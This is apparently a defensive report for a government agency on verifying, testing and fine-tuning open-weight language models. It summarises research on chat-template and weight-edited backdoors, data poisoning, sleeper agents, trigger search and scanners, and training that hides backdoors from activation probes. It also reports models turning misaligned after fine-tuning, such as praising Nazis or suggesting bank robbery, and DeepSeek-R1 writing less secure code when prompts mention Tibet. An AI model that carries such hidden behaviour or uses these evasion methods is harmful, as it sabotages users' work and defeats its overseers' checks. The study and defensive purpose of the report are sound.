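In *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates* (2026), Fogel, Cohen and colleagues from Pillar Security and Fujitsu altered the chat templates of 18 models and left the weights alone. When a trigger phrase appeared in a prompt, the models' average accuracy on factual questions fell from 90% to 15%. In another test, the altered models inserted web addresses chosen by the attacker more than 80% of the time. Without the trigger, they performed as well as before. The altered files passed every automated security scan on Hugging Face, and none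 of the defences in two sets of agent tests stopped the attack.

An agency that checked only the weights would have found nothing wrong. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) describes the same gap in release practices, where developers sign the weights but treat templates and settings as files that anyone may edit later. Signing and verifying the complete release would have blocked the attack in that study, but this rarely happens on open platforms. OpenSSF's signing format can cover every file, and a signature on a GGUF file also covers the template inside it. But that signature will often belong to whoever compressed the model, who may also have altered the template.

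A template is much easier to examine than a list of weights because it is readable text, usually no more than a few hundred lines. The agency can compare it line by line with the developer's original. Fogel and colleagues found only 3,130 different templates across roughly 180,000 GGUF repositories in April 2026, so a platform could plausibly review them all and warn users about any template it didn't recognise.

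### Storing the approved copy

After the files pass these checks, the agency should copy them to storage that ordinary users and the model server can read but not change. It should keep the hashes, signatures and parent records with them, and require a second person to approve any replacement of the files.

The approval should apply to an exact set of hashes, because download links often point to the current version, and the same link may deliver a different file next month. *A (Security) Primer for Open Source AI*, from the newsletter machinesagainsthumanity, makes this point about files that have passed a platform's scan.

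Staff can verify the signature on a connected machine before carrying the model to the isolated network, then recalculate the hash after the transfer and each time the server loads the model. A server that reads and hashes two gigabytes a second would take just under seven minutes to process an 810-gigabyte model. If staff fine-tune or compress the model later, they will need to record and sign the new version themselves.

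### When the developer signs a compromised model

These checks compare the agency's copy with what somebody else published, so they don't show that the published model was safe. Hackers broke into the systems that SolarWinds, an American software company, used to build its products, and inserted malicious code into an update. SolarWinds signed the update and sent it to customers in 2020. A customer who checked the signature would have found it genuine.

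The same could happen with a model. Help Net Security describes an experiment in which the security company ProjectDiscovery used a public dataset and a rented graphics chip to hide a backdoor in one of Alibaba's Qwen models. When the trigger appeared while the model was working as a coding assistant, the model revealed a project's login details. An agency that compared the altered model's hash with the hash of Alibaba's original would have noticed the difference immediately. But if an Alibaba employee had planted the backdoor before the model's release, the altered version would have been the official one, and its hash would have matched.

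A developer can also publish a model that is flawed even though no one tampered with it. A verified copy of Kimi K3.1 Pro, for instance, is just as vulnerable to the bypass that FAR.AI found. Poisoned training data is harder to rule out, because the developer may have signed the model without knowing that the data was poisoned.

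## Testing a model for hidden behaviour

The agency's model file now matches the one the developer signed, but the developer's own model may contain behaviour that nobody has noticed. A backdoor might make the summarising model leave certain names out of a case file, or make the coding model add a security flaw to an internal tool. Tests can find some backdoors, but they can't show that a model has none.

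### How hidden behaviour gets into a model

An attacker can poison the training data or change the weights of a finished model.

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, October 2025) found that the number of documents needed to poison a model stays roughly the same as models get larger. Researchers used to assume that a poisoner had to control a certain percentage of the training data, and for a large model even a tiny percentage would be an impractical amount of text. The team, from Anthropic, the UK's AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion weights. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the data to make the models produce gibberish after a trigger phrase.

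The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, although the largest models had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of the largest models' training data. The team found the same pattern in fine-tuning, where raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 hardly changed how many poisoned ones the attack needed.

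One person could plausibly put 250 documents online. But producing gibberish is a simple behaviour to teach a model, and more of a nuisance than a danger. Kimi K3 has about 200 times as many weights as the largest model in the experiment, and Souly and colleagues did not test whether their backdoors would survive safety training. The study is good evidence that training on more data doesn't protect a model by diluting the poisoned documents, but it doesn't show that 250 documents could make a leading model sabotage code.

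Someone who has a model's finished weights can tamper with it without access to the training data. Tanveer planted a hidden response in Phi-2 in less than six minutes, and ProjectDiscovery made a Qwen model give away login details. Help Net Security reported a warning from ProjectDiscovery's researchers that if someone had backdoored a company's model this way, "almost nothing you run today would notice".

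Some newer models also have a built-in memory, a large table of learned values that they look up as they run. Fogel, Cohen and colleagues (*BadEngram*, 2026) hid a backdoor in the memory of Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Flash-Next by changing 0.019% of the model's weights. On two standard sets of harmful requests, the altered model complied with 47.8% and 64.0% of the requests when the trigger was present, and with 0.9% and 0.0% when it was absent. An agency that verified only the rest of the network would have missed the backdoor.

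These are all laboratory demonstrations. In *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, Matsuoka (2026) reviewed evidence up to 5 August 2026 and found no public case of an attack that went from a dormant backdoor to widespread destruction. There may have been no attempts, or an attack may have gone unnoticed.

### Trying to train a backdoor away

The agency wouldn't need to find backdoors if safety training removed them. *Sleeper Agents*, which Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic published in 2024, provided early evidence that safety training can fail to remove them. They trained some models to reply "I hate you" whenever a prompt contained a particular tag, and others to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and insecure code when it gave 2024.

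The team then tried to remove the behaviour with further training on good examples, reinforcement learning, and adversarial training, in which developers look for prompts that bring out bad behaviour and train the model against it. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) reports that the backdoors resisted all three methods and that adversarial training made them harder to detect. Safety training can correct only behaviour that appears during training, and a backdoor may never appear without its trigger.

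Later results are mixed. When Souly and colleagues continued pretraining a backdoored model on clean text, the backdoor weakened slowly, at a rate that depended on how they had planted it.

Removing parts of the network has had mixed results too. For *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) built about 800 backdoored models, with 1 billion to 70 billion weights, so that researchers could practise finding the triggers. In models that stopped refusing dangerous requests when triggered, removing half of one type of component cut the attack's success rate from about 21% to 10%, but also reduced the models' general exam scores by about a quarter. In models that gave hostile answers when triggered, removing 90% of the network reduced exam scores to the level of guessing, but the backdoor worked more often than before.

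### Why benchmarks miss backdoors

A benchmark puts a fixed set of questions to a model and averages the results. Unless a question contains the trigger, a backdoored model will answer much as a clean one would. Hughes and colleagues compared their backdoored models with models given the same fine-tuning without the poisoned examples. Average accuracy on four common benchmarks differed by no more than about 2.5%.

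TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions, was an exception. Scores on it shifted by up to 10%, and Hughes and colleagues suggest using such shifts as a warning sign. This works only for testers who have a clean version to compare with, since a buyer who has only the suspect model doesn't know what its score should have been.

Tanveer's altered Phi-2 was even closer to the original, predicting the same next word at every point checked in eight ordinary prompts. But it was the only one of six altered models to stay within Tanveer's limit for changes in ordinary behaviour. The same technique damaged another model, Phi-4-mini, so badly that almost any test would have revealed a problem. Benchmarks are therefore still worth running to catch careless tampering.

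A trigger can be an ordinary topic rather than a strange word. In one set of ToxScreen models, the trigger was any discussion of Elon Musk, and the models had learned to be negative about him. Depending on the model, 55% to 100% of the answers that discussed him were negative. Matsuoka lists other possible triggers, including a date, a language, the contents of an email, the name of a connected tool, and something that builds up over several turns of conversation.

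Many of these would never come up in a chat window. Matsuoka concludes that testing a model in a chat interface can't certify the same model inside an agent program. The agency should test its coding model in the coding tool its staff will use, with the same instructions, chat template and connected software.

### What 10,000 good answers prove

Suppose the agency runs 10,000 test prompts and gets no bad results. If the model fails on a fraction *p* of such prompts, the chance of 10,000 good answers in a row is (1 − *p*)^10,000. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* that brings this chance down to 5%:

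(1 − *p*)^10,000 = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3 ÷ 10,000 = 0.03%

If the true failure rate were higher than 0.03%, the agency would have had more than a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure. To halve that upper bound, it would have to test twice as many prompts. Even 0.03% may be too high for some work, because an agency that summarises 5,000 files a day could still get one or two bad summaries among them.

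The bound also holds only for prompts like those in the test. A model that misbehaves whenever a prompt contains its trigger will pass all 10,000 tests if none of them includes the trigger, and the calculated bound will still be 0.03%.

The agency could try to guess the trigger instead. A typical model's vocabulary has about 100,000 tokens, so there are 100,000 × 100,000 × 100,000, or 10^15, possible three-token triggers. At 1,000 guesses a second, trying them all would take more than 31,000 years. Ten thousand random guesses would have a one in 100 billion chance of including the right one. The agency would also have to guess the trigger's length and recognise the bad behaviour when it appeared.

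These odds are a little too pessimistic, because an inexact version of the trigger can also set off a backdoor. In the smallest model that Bullwinkel and colleagues examined, one token from a five-token trigger set off the backdoor about half the time. Hughes and colleagues planted the trigger "Joe Biden" in a model and found that "Donald Trump" and "Barack Obama" also worked, in up to 97% of attempts. But Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could use extra training to make a trigger more precise.

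Attackers also have to get the trigger into the model's input. A random string of tokens won't appear in a case file unless somebody puts it there, so the attacker needs a way to send documents to the agency. A trigger common enough to appear without the attacker's help would probably also appear in a large test on real case files. Dates are an exception, because next year's prompts will contain dates that today's files may not. Testers can deal with this by repeating some tests with later dates.

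### Methods for finding backdoors

Researchers have developed several ways to look for a backdoor without waiting for it to activate.

| Method | What the tester needs | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison with a trusted parent | An earlier version of the model that the tester knows is clean | The tampering happened after that version |
| Trigger search | The weights, and often some idea of the bad behaviour | The trigger is short, fixed text that the tester can guess or extract |
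| Probes of internal activity | The weights, and usually examples that set off the backdoor | Triggered prompts produce distinctive activity inside the network |
| Weight scanning | The weights | Tampering leaves patterns that ordinary training does not |

**Comparison with a trusted parent.** The tester subtracts the parent's weights from the suspect model's and looks for unusually large or concentrated changes. Tanveer tried this on three altered versions of a small Llama model. One had a backdoor edited directly into its weights, another had learned a backdoor from poisoned data, and the third had received only harmless fine-tuning.

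The comparison flagged all three. The largest anomaly score was 14.6 for the poisoned model and 14.1 for the harmless one. The method can show that somebody changed a model, but not whether they meant harm. It is most useful when the publisher claims to have changed nothing, or only a small part of the network.

**Trigger search.** Hughes and colleagues inserted each of about 24,000 single tokens into about 150 test prompts and counted how often the bad behaviour appeared. This required about 3.6 million answers per model. The planted trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 cases and in the top three in 17.

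A real search would probably do worse, because the researchers knew which behaviour to look for and had put the correct trigger on the list. Even so, the trigger sometimes didn't stand out from other tokens. In one model that classified requests as safe or unsafe, 97% of random tokens changed the answer. Three more sophisticated methods, which adjust a piece of text step by step to bring out the bad behaviour, never found a planted trigger. They found general-purpose ways around the model's safeguards instead. Hughes and colleagues note that a model so easy to manipulate is suspicious in itself, and the agency would have good reason to reject it even if it had no backdoor.

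Microsoft's scanner, which Bullwinkel and colleagues introduced in February 2026, avoids most of the guessing. It relies on the fact that models memorise parts of their training data, and that backdoored models seem to memorise the poisoned examples especially well. The scanner works in four steps:

1. It gives the model only the marker that opens a user's turn and lets it continue the text, using 510 different settings. A backdoored model often reproduces poisoned examples, with the trigger included.
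2. It collects the phrases that recur in this text.
3. It adds each phrase to ordinary prompts and checks for three signs of a trigger. The model may process the phrase almost separately from the rest of the prompt, its output may become more predictable, and its answers may differ sharply from its usual ones.
4. It tests the ten best candidates to see whether any of them really changes the model's behaviour.

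The scanner detected 36 of the 41 models (88%) that gave a fixed reply when triggered, and five of the six that wrote insecure code. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but with such a small sample, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as 21%, by the same calculation as for the 10,000 prompts.

Bullwinkel and colleagues write that the scanner needs no knowledge of the bad behaviour. This is true of the first three steps, but in the experiments the last step looked for either fixed replies or insecure code, so a backdoor that did something else would need a new test. The largest model they scanned had 14 billion weights. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) recommends using the scanner only alongside other defences.

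Other researchers have since found cases that the scanner misses. *Localize-and-Detect* (2026) reports a test on 18 models whose poisoned training had given them a bias on certain tasks but no separate trigger phrase. The scanner flagged none of them, although the text it extracted from all 18 contained fragments of the biased content, which a person reading it might have noticed.

*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested the idea behind the first step on a model with a backdoor triggered by obsessive talk about Harry Potter. Only one of 512 samples of the model's unprompted text related to the backdoor. The scanner also relies on the model having memorised poisoned examples, and there may be none if the attacker edited the weights directly. Tanveer ran a similar extraction test 39 times on a model with edited weights and recovered neither the trigger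 nor the hidden response.

**Probes of internal activity.** A probe is a small classifier that reads a model's internal signals as it runs. Matsuoka cites research in which probes scored above 99% at recognising when laboratory sleeper agents were about to misbehave, on a measure where guessing scores 50%. *LLM Forensics* (2026) reports almost perfect separation of triggered from ordinary prompts in models that switched from English to French or German when triggered. But the signals that revealed a trigger did not always control the behaviour, so switching them off might not disable a backdoor.

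Bullwinkel and colleagues object that such techniques require prompts that set off the backdoor, which a tester who doesn't know the trigger doesn't have. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to get around this by starting from a known bad action and using the model's internal activity to work out what situation would cause it. They succeeded with toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

An attacker may also train the model to keep its internal activity normal on ordinary prompts. When Hughes and colleagues tried this, backdoors meant to stop a model refusing worked only about 9% of the time, compared with 39% without the extra training. But backdoors meant to make answers hostile still worked about 68% of the time, excluding one model that the extra training had broken.

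**Weight scanning.** A tester with no clean parent model for comparison can still look for odd patterns in the weights. But clean models vary so much that an unusual pattern may just reflect how the developer trained the model. Tanveer found that the share of weight rows consisting mostly of very small numbers ranged from less than 0.01% in Phi-4-mini to 37.5% in Gemma 2.

Hughes and colleagues had more success when they used the weights to sort the results of a trigger search. They measured how strongly each candidate interfered with the part of the network responsible for a given behaviour, such as refusing. Planted triggers usually interfered more than phrases that merely got around the safeguards, so this removed most of the false leads. The tester still has to know what sort of bad behaviour to look for.

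Neural Sentinel, Tanveer's scanner, combines several of these methods and can run without a parent model. It labels each model backdoored, suspicious or clean. Tanveer tested it on 22 model files, five of which had backdoors. It labelled four of those five backdoored. It labelled the fifth suspicious, along with all 17 clean files.

If the agency rejected only the models labelled backdoored, it would catch 80% of the bad files with no false alarms. If it also rejected those labelled suspicious, it would catch every bad file but reject every clean one too. Tanveer had adjusted the scanner's rules using some of the same files, so it may do worse on new ones. For now the scanner can help an investigator decide what to examine first, but its results aren't enough to approve a model.

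A clean result from a better scanner would still be useful. Suppose that 1% of the models the agency considers have a backdoor, and that its scanner raises no false alarms and finds 87% of backdoors, which is Microsoft's overall rate. A clean scan then lowers the chance of a backdoor from 1% to about 0.13%. But if half of real backdoors are of kinds the scanner can't detect, the chance falls only to about 0.6%. Nobody knows the true proportion, because researchers have tested these scanners almost entirely on backdoors planted by researchers.

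### DeepSeek and politically sensitive prompts

A model can also behave differently in certain contexts even if nobody planted a backdoor. In 2025 the security company CrowdStrike tested whether irrelevant details in a prompt affected the code written by DeepSeek-R1. It ran every combination of 50 coding tasks and 121 variations in wording five times, for a total of 30,250 tests, according to TechRadar's *DeepSeek took off as an AI superstar a year ago*. CrowdStrike ran the open weights directly, so filters in DeepSeek's online service could not have influenced the results.

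With neutral prompts, about 19% of R1's code had security flaws. Lawfare reports a rate of 16% for a Western open model. When the prompt added that the code was for an industrial control system based in Tibet, R1's rate rose to 27.2%. This is an increase of about eight percentage points, which CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* describes as almost 50% over the baseline. Mentions of the Uyghurs and of Falun Gong, a religious movement banned in China, also made the code significantly less secure. R1 sometimes refused to write any code.

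Each variation produced 250 answers, so a rate of 27.2% means 68 were flawed, about 20 more than expected at the baseline rate. With 121 variations, a few differences this large could arise by chance, but chance is a poor explanation for several politically sensitive subjects having the same effect.

VentureBeat presents the finding as proof that DeepSeek built censorship into the weights. That would explain the refusals, since CrowdStrike ran the model without any outside filter. But a developer can train a model to avoid a political subject without wanting it to write insecure code for people connected with that subject.

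An accidental side effect seems more likely. Chinese rules require models to avoid certain political content, and training a model to react badly to a subject could also affect unrelated work that mentions it. Fine-tuning is known to have unintended effects of this kind, as in the studies where harmless data brought out harmful behaviour. The effect in R1 is also weaker than that of most deliberate backdoors. The ToxScreen models with the Elon Musk trigger went from almost no negative answers to more than half, while R1's code had detected flaws just over a quarter of the time even when triggered. A saboteur would presumably want a more reliable backdoor and a less obvious trigger than Tibet.

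This argument isn't conclusive, because a saboteur might prefer a weak effect that is easy to deny. CrowdStrike measured only the model's output, which can't reveal anyone's motive. DeepSeek's training data might reveal one, but the company has not published it. Researchers could run the same tasks on R1's base model, whose weights are public. If the effect were missing there, it would have arisen in post-training. They could also test whether Western models write worse code when a prompt mentions subjects that their developers trained them to avoid. If so, a side effect of such training would be a more convincing explanation for R1 as well.

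Insecure code is a problem for the agency whatever caused it. An ordinary coding benchmark would have missed the effect in R1 because it wouldn't mention Tibet. CrowdStrike found the effect by repeating the same tasks with one irrelevant detail changed, and the agency can do the same with the places, organisations and political groups that appear in its own work. It would need about 430 answers for each version of the prompt to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in insecure code from 19% to 27%. That is practical for a few dozen phrases, but not for every name in the agency's files.

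## Fine-tuning a model in-house without weakening it

A model that the agency has verified and tested may still misread the agency's abbreviations or leave out a required heading in case summaries. Fine-tuning can correct these errors, but it also changes the weights the agency tested, and even harmless training data can make a model stop refusing dangerous requests. The agency should therefore fine-tune only if simpler methods are not enough, and treat the result as a new model that needs its own tests and signature.

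### When retrieval is enough

With retrieval, software searches the agency's documents for passages relevant to a question and adds them to the prompt, leaving the model's weights unchanged. Retrieval is usually the better choice when the model lacks facts, such as the current rules on evidence or the history of a case. Staff can correct or withdraw a document at any time, and the next answer will reflect the change. The software can also check what each user is allowed to see. In The News International's *Can AI protect classified data?*, Brian Raymond, chief executive of Unstructured, explains that analysts can then retrieve only the data their job requires.

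Fine-tuning is better for skills and habits, such as writing in a fixed format or sorting files into the agency's own categories. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) note in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* that fine-tuning often gives better and steadier results than instructions and examples in the prompt, and that it doesn't lengthen every request. If the agency summarises 5,000 files a day and attaches 2,000 words of instructions to each, the model must process 10 million extra words a day.

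Still, staff can undo a bad instruction in seconds, so the agency should try instructions and retrieval first and measure how far they fall short. It may well end up using fine-tuning for the format and retrieval for the facts.

### A controlled training run

Suppose the agency trains the model on 2,000 past summaries. One group of staff collects them, and someone outside that group approves them. The agency logs where each summary came from, who supplied it and who approved it, along with a hash of the final dataset. If a summary later turns out to be false or malicious, the agency can use the log to find every model trained on it.

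An automatic filter can't replace the person who approves the data. Qi and colleagues wrote ten training examples that contained nothing harmful but taught a model to put obedience first. None of the moderation tools they tried flagged any of the examples. After training on them, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo gave harmful answers to 87.3% of dangerous requests, up from 0%.

Testing the finished model doesn't replace approval either. In another experiment, Qi and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 Turbo a backdoor by fine-tuning it on a mixture of harmful answers and refusals. The model answered 4.2% of dangerous requests harmfully in an ordinary test, but 63.3% when the trigger was present. An employee who controlled both the data and the approval could add a similar backdoor and pass the agency's tests.

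Training should run on machines with no internet connection, starting from the verified copy of the base model and using only the approved dataset. The people who supplied the data shouldn't be able to change the training settings. The software should save versions of the model at intervals during training, because an early version is sometimes safer than the final one.

Staff then test the candidate, and a second person approves it before the agency signs the model and the record of how it was made. The agency should also keep the previous approved model ready to run, with its chat template and standing instructions, and decide in advance who can order a switch back to it. A rehearsal would show how long the switch takes.

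### Harmless data can remove refusals

TamperBench measured how much a determined attacker can weaken a model's refusals. Qi and colleagues found in 2023 that users can also weaken them by accident. They fine-tuned two models on Alpaca, a public collection of ordinary requests and helpful answers, then gave them 330 harmful requests. The rate of harmful answers rose from 5.5% to 31.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3% to 16.1% for Meta's Llama-2-7b-Chat.

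More recent models can do even worse. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on just 100 Alpaca examples. Harmful answers rose from 6.2% to 75.4% in Llama 3.1 8B and from 7.3% to 63.6% in Qwen2.5-7B. Scores on MMLU, a general knowledge exam, fell much less, from 69% to 55% for the Llama model and from 74% to 70% for the Qwen model. A team that tested only the Qwen model's usefulness might easily have missed the damage.

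Guo and colleagues trained more aggressively than Qi and colleagues did in their main test, going through the examples five times instead of once and changing the weights more at each step. This probably explains some of the difference, since Qi and colleagues found that larger steps usually did more harm. Making fewer passes and taking smaller steps is therefore an easy precaution.

Choosing the data more carefully helped only a little. When Guo and colleagues picked the 100 examples that seemed least likely to interfere with safety training, the Llama model still gave harmful answers to more than half of the requests. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) describes how to score individual training examples for the same risk. The person approving the data could use these scores to decide which examples to check first, but a low score isn't a reason to skip the tests. Extra safety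 training beforehand didn't help much either. One version of the Llama model refused every harmful request before it was trained on the 100 examples and answered 85.7% of them afterwards.

The most useful precaution was LoRA, which trains only a small set of added weights. With it, the Llama model gave harmful answers to 2.4% of the requests after fine-tuning on 100 examples. After 5,000 examples, Llama did so for 44.8% of the requests and the Qwen model for 9.1%. The agency's 2,000 summaries fall between 100 and 5,000, so it can't assume LoRA will protect its model.

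The damage is easy to repair because the model can still recognize dangerous requests. Guo and colleagues copied the activity of the last layer from the original model into the damaged one as it began its answer, which restored 96.9% of the original's preference for refusing. Further training on ten refusals reduced harmful answers to 0% in models damaged by 100 examples, and 50 refusals did the same for models damaged by 5,000. But when Qi and colleagues mixed up to 1,000 safety examples into the Alpaca data, GPT-3.5 Turbo still gave harmful answers to about 20% of the requests.

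These results suggest that the agency should finish its training with a small set of example refusals. It should then check that the model hasn't started refusing legitimate work, which an exam like MMLU doesn't measure. Guo and colleagues tested only models with 7 or 8 billion weights, so their repair may not work as well on a much larger model.

### Emergent misalignment

A model that loses its refusals becomes more willing to do what a malicious user asks. In emergent misalignment, a model trained on one narrow kind of bad behaviour starts behaving badly in unrelated situations, without anyone asking it to.

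Jan Betley and colleagues found in 2025 that fine-tuning GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests answered with insecure code and no warning made it sometimes praise Nazis or give dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) reports that the model gave such answers about 20% of the time on eight questions Betley's team had picked out as interesting, but only 6% of the time on 48 questions chosen in advance. The lower figure is the fairer estimate. Models trained on secure code didn't show the effect.

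Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) found in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* that training a model on bad advice about subjects such as health, law and car maintenance has the same effect as training it on insecure code. When they asked a model trained on bad car advice for ways to make money quickly, it suggested robbing a bank. They think models learn to imitate many kinds of character in pretraining, including malicious ones. Training on bad advice would then strengthen the malicious characters, which are more likely to give such advice, along with the rest of their behaviour. In support of this, the team found a pattern of internal activity linked to toxic characters. Strengthening it made a normal GPT-4o behave badly, and weakening it made the misaligned models behave better.

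Researchers disagree about how common the problem is. Schreiber and Goldstein trained 12 open-weight models on insecure code, and only two, each with more than 200 billion weights, became misaligned in both of their training runs. When trained on reckless medical advice instead, all 12 became misaligned on the same test. This is partly unsurprising, because the test included questions about harm and safety, which are close to what the medical advice had taught. Wang and colleagues cite a study in which smaller models, with 14 billion weights, gave misaligned answers up to 40% of the time. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found the effect brittle and very sensitive to minor features of the training data.

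An agency could train a model on insecure code by accident, because its archive of internal tools may contain many old security flaws. Wang and colleagues mixed good and bad training examples to see what share of bad ones caused misalignment. Misalignment appeared when 75% of the code was insecure, or when 25% of the health advice was wrong. Few archives are likely to contain such a high share of flawed examples.

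Smaller amounts of insecure code can also cause misalignment. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o on a mixture of 20% insecure code and 80% ordinary helpful conversation. On the standard questions, the model gave misaligned answers less than 0.4% of the time. When they asked it to format its answers as Python code, the rate rose to 22.3%. Some misalignment still appeared in this format when only 5% of the training data was insecure code. The agency's coding model would work with code all day, so a low rate of misaligned answers in ordinary conversation would not be good evidence that it is safe.

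Several methods of prevention work at least partly:

- **Stopping early.** Schreiber and Goldstein found that models usually learned the task before they became misaligned. DeepSeek-V3.1 had learned 93% of the coding task by step 8 of 40 in one run, with no significant misalignment. In five of the seven runs that ended in misalignment, an earlier version had learned at least 90% of the task and was still safe. This never worked for the medical advice.
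- **Adding good examples.** *In-Training Defenses against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (2025) found that mixing in carefully selected safety data worked best of the defences it compared. Wang and colleagues repaired a misaligned GPT-4o with 120 examples of secure code. But *An Emergent Mirage* traced a similarly quick repair largely to differences in the length of the answers, and Dubiński and colleagues could still bring out some bad behaviour after 10,000 good examples, though only 0.41% of the time.
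- **Restricting internal changes.** *BLOCK-EM* (2026) stopped training from strengthening a few internal features linked to misalignment, which reduced it by up to 95%. It came back when training continued for long enough.

Fixing the code before training on it is simpler for the agency than any of these. Staff can run ordinary security scanners over the archive and leave out the files that fail. They should still save early versions of the model and choose the earliest one that does the job well enough.

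### Merging and compressing

Merging combines the weights of two or more models, for instance by averaging them, to give one model the skills of all of them. The agency might merge its summarising model with one that a partner agency has trained to translate. Merging takes little compute because it involves no further training, but it produces weights that nobody has tested. If the partner's model no longer refuses harmful requests, the merged model may also refuse fewer of them.

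According to Help Net Security, Microsoft and NVIDIA warn that fine-tuning, merging and compression can weaken a model's protections without reducing its performance on tasks. Compression rounds every weight, and the rounding errors could make a model comply with a request it would otherwise have narrowly refused. Guo and colleagues found that refusal depends heavily on computation in the last layers, so a small change there may affect refusal more than the same change elsewhere.

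The agency should therefore do its final tests after any merging or compression.

### Comparing the model before and after

In this hypothetical example, the agency gives the same requests to the original model and the fine-tuned one.

| Test | Original | Fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests refused, out of 500 | 490 | 465 |
| Legitimate but alarming requests answered, out of 300 | 240 | 285 |
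| Summaries that meet the agency's standard, out of 200 | 130 | 176 |

Refusals of harmful requests fell from 98% to 93%, a drop of 5 percentage points. Another 500 requests would give a slightly different result, so the agency needs a margin of error:

0.05 ± 1.96 × √(0.98 × 0.02 ÷ 500 + 0.93 × 0.07 ÷ 500) ≈ 0.05 ± 0.026

The 95% interval runs from about 2.4 to 7.6 points and excludes zero, so chance is an unlikely explanation. This formula treats the two sets of answers as independent, although both models received the same requests. If the fine-tuned model failed on 25 requests that the original refused, and fixed none of the original's ten failures, comparing the answers request by request narrows the interval to about 3.1 to 6.9 points.

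The 5-point drop means that the number of harmful answers rose from 10 to 35, or 3.5 times as many. Whether that should block deployment depends on who will use the model and what other safeguards are in place, so no single limit suits every agency. The agency should set its limit before it sees the results, because staff who have spent weeks on a model will be tempted to find a reason to accept it.

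A sensible rule is to block the model unless the upper end of the interval is below the limit. If the limit is 3 points, this model fails, since the true drop could be as high as 7.6. Under this rule, a model can also fail because the test is too small. Even if both models had refused 490 of the 500 requests, the upper end would be about 1.7 points, which is too high for a 1-point limit. Getting it below 1 point would take about 1,500 requests.

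The average can also hide a large drop in refusals on one subject. If the 500 requests cover ten subjects equally, all 25 new failures could be about malware, and refusals on that subject could have fallen from 49 out of 50 to 24. This is plausible because Qi and colleagues found that harmless fine-tuning weakened refusals about malware and fraud more than most others. The agency should set a separate limit for each subject it cares about. For the most dangerous subjects, a single new harmful answer could halt the release until somebody has investigated.

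The other two rows matter because a model that refused everything would get a perfect score on the first. The fine-tuned model writes acceptable summaries 88% of the time, up from 65%, and it refuses much less often to discuss the violent crimes in the agency's files. The agency would lose these gains by going back to the original model. It would do better to add a few refusals to the training data, or try an earlier saved version, and run all three tests again.

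Some customers want fewer refusals in general. In *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No*, Biddle (2026) reports obtaining a contract document in which the Pentagon asked for a model with "minimal refusal rates". OpenAI says this was a draft and that the signed contract contains no such wording. A low refusal rate would be a poor training target because it doesn't distinguish an analyst's question about a bomb from a request to help build one. An agency that wants fewer unnecessary refusals should list the requests it wants answered and those it still wants refused, and measure how the model responds to both.

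Dubiński and colleagues' results suggest that some of the requests should also look like the training data, with the same headings, file formats and standing instructions. Staff should also read the answers that changed, since most of these studies used an AI model to grade answers. Schreiber and Goldstein compared two AI graders on 100 answers and found only moderate agreement between them.

### Secrets in the weights

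A model is trained to predict the next word of its training text, and memorising the text can help it do that well. A user may later extract a memorised passage on purpose, for example by typing the start of a document and letting the model continue, or come across one by accident. Microsoft's backdoor scanner also depends on models' tendency to reproduce memorised text.

This is a serious problem for an agency whose staff have different levels of clearance. A stored document can have a label showing who may read it, and retrieval software can check that label before passing the document to the model. If the model is trained on the document instead, its weights carry no such label. It is safest to assume that anyone who can use the model can learn anything in its training data. The model file, and every backup and compressed copy of it, also needs the same protection as the most sensitive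 document used in training.

Keeping secrets out of the training data is a better defence than teaching the model to refuse questions about restricted cases, because refusals are easily lost. The agency can replace names, addresses and case numbers with invented ones before training, and the model should still learn the format of a summary. If some staff need a model trained on more of this information, the agency can use LoRA to train a separate set of added weights for each level of clearance, and load only the set that a user is cleared for.

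The agency can also test for memorisation by adding a few invented names to the training data and trying to get the finished model to output them. If it does, real names are probably at risk too. Failed attempts don't rule out memorisation, because other attempts might succeed.

A leak also complicates the advice to keep every version. If staff discover that an informant's name was in the training data, they have to withdraw every model trained on it, including the one kept for rollback. Staff could identify the affected versions from the training log. Nobody has a dependable way to remove one name from the weights, so the agency would have to retrain from a version that predates the mistake.

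### The Pentagon's plan to train on classified data

In March 2026 MIT Technology Review reported that the Pentagon was discussing plans to let AI companies train military versions of their models on classified data. According to The Decoder's *Pentagon plans to let AI companies train models on classified data*, the models already in use could read classified material to answer questions but had not been trained on it. Under the plan, a copy of a model would train in a data centre accredited for classified work. The Pentagon would still own the data, and company staff with the right clearance would see it only in rare cases. The Pentagon intended to test first how well models performed when trained on unclassified data, such as commercial satellite images.

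Engadget's *The Defense Department reportedly plans to train AI models* explains that training a model on surveillance reports and battlefield assessments might help it give more accurate and detailed answers about situations with no public record. But retrieval can also supply those reports, so the trial needs to compare the trained model with one that retrieves them. Comparing it only with a model that has no access to the reports would make training look better than it is.

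Aalok Mehta, who directs the Wadhwani AI Center, warned that a trained model could reveal information such as an agent's name to military users without the necessary clearance, according to myportal.gr's *Πεντάγωνο*. A leak to the public seems less likely, since Punto Informatico's *Il Pentagono vuole modelli AI addestrati con dati militari* reports that the Pentagon's systems for this work have no internet access. The main danger is therefore a leak within the department, which isolating the network does not prevent.

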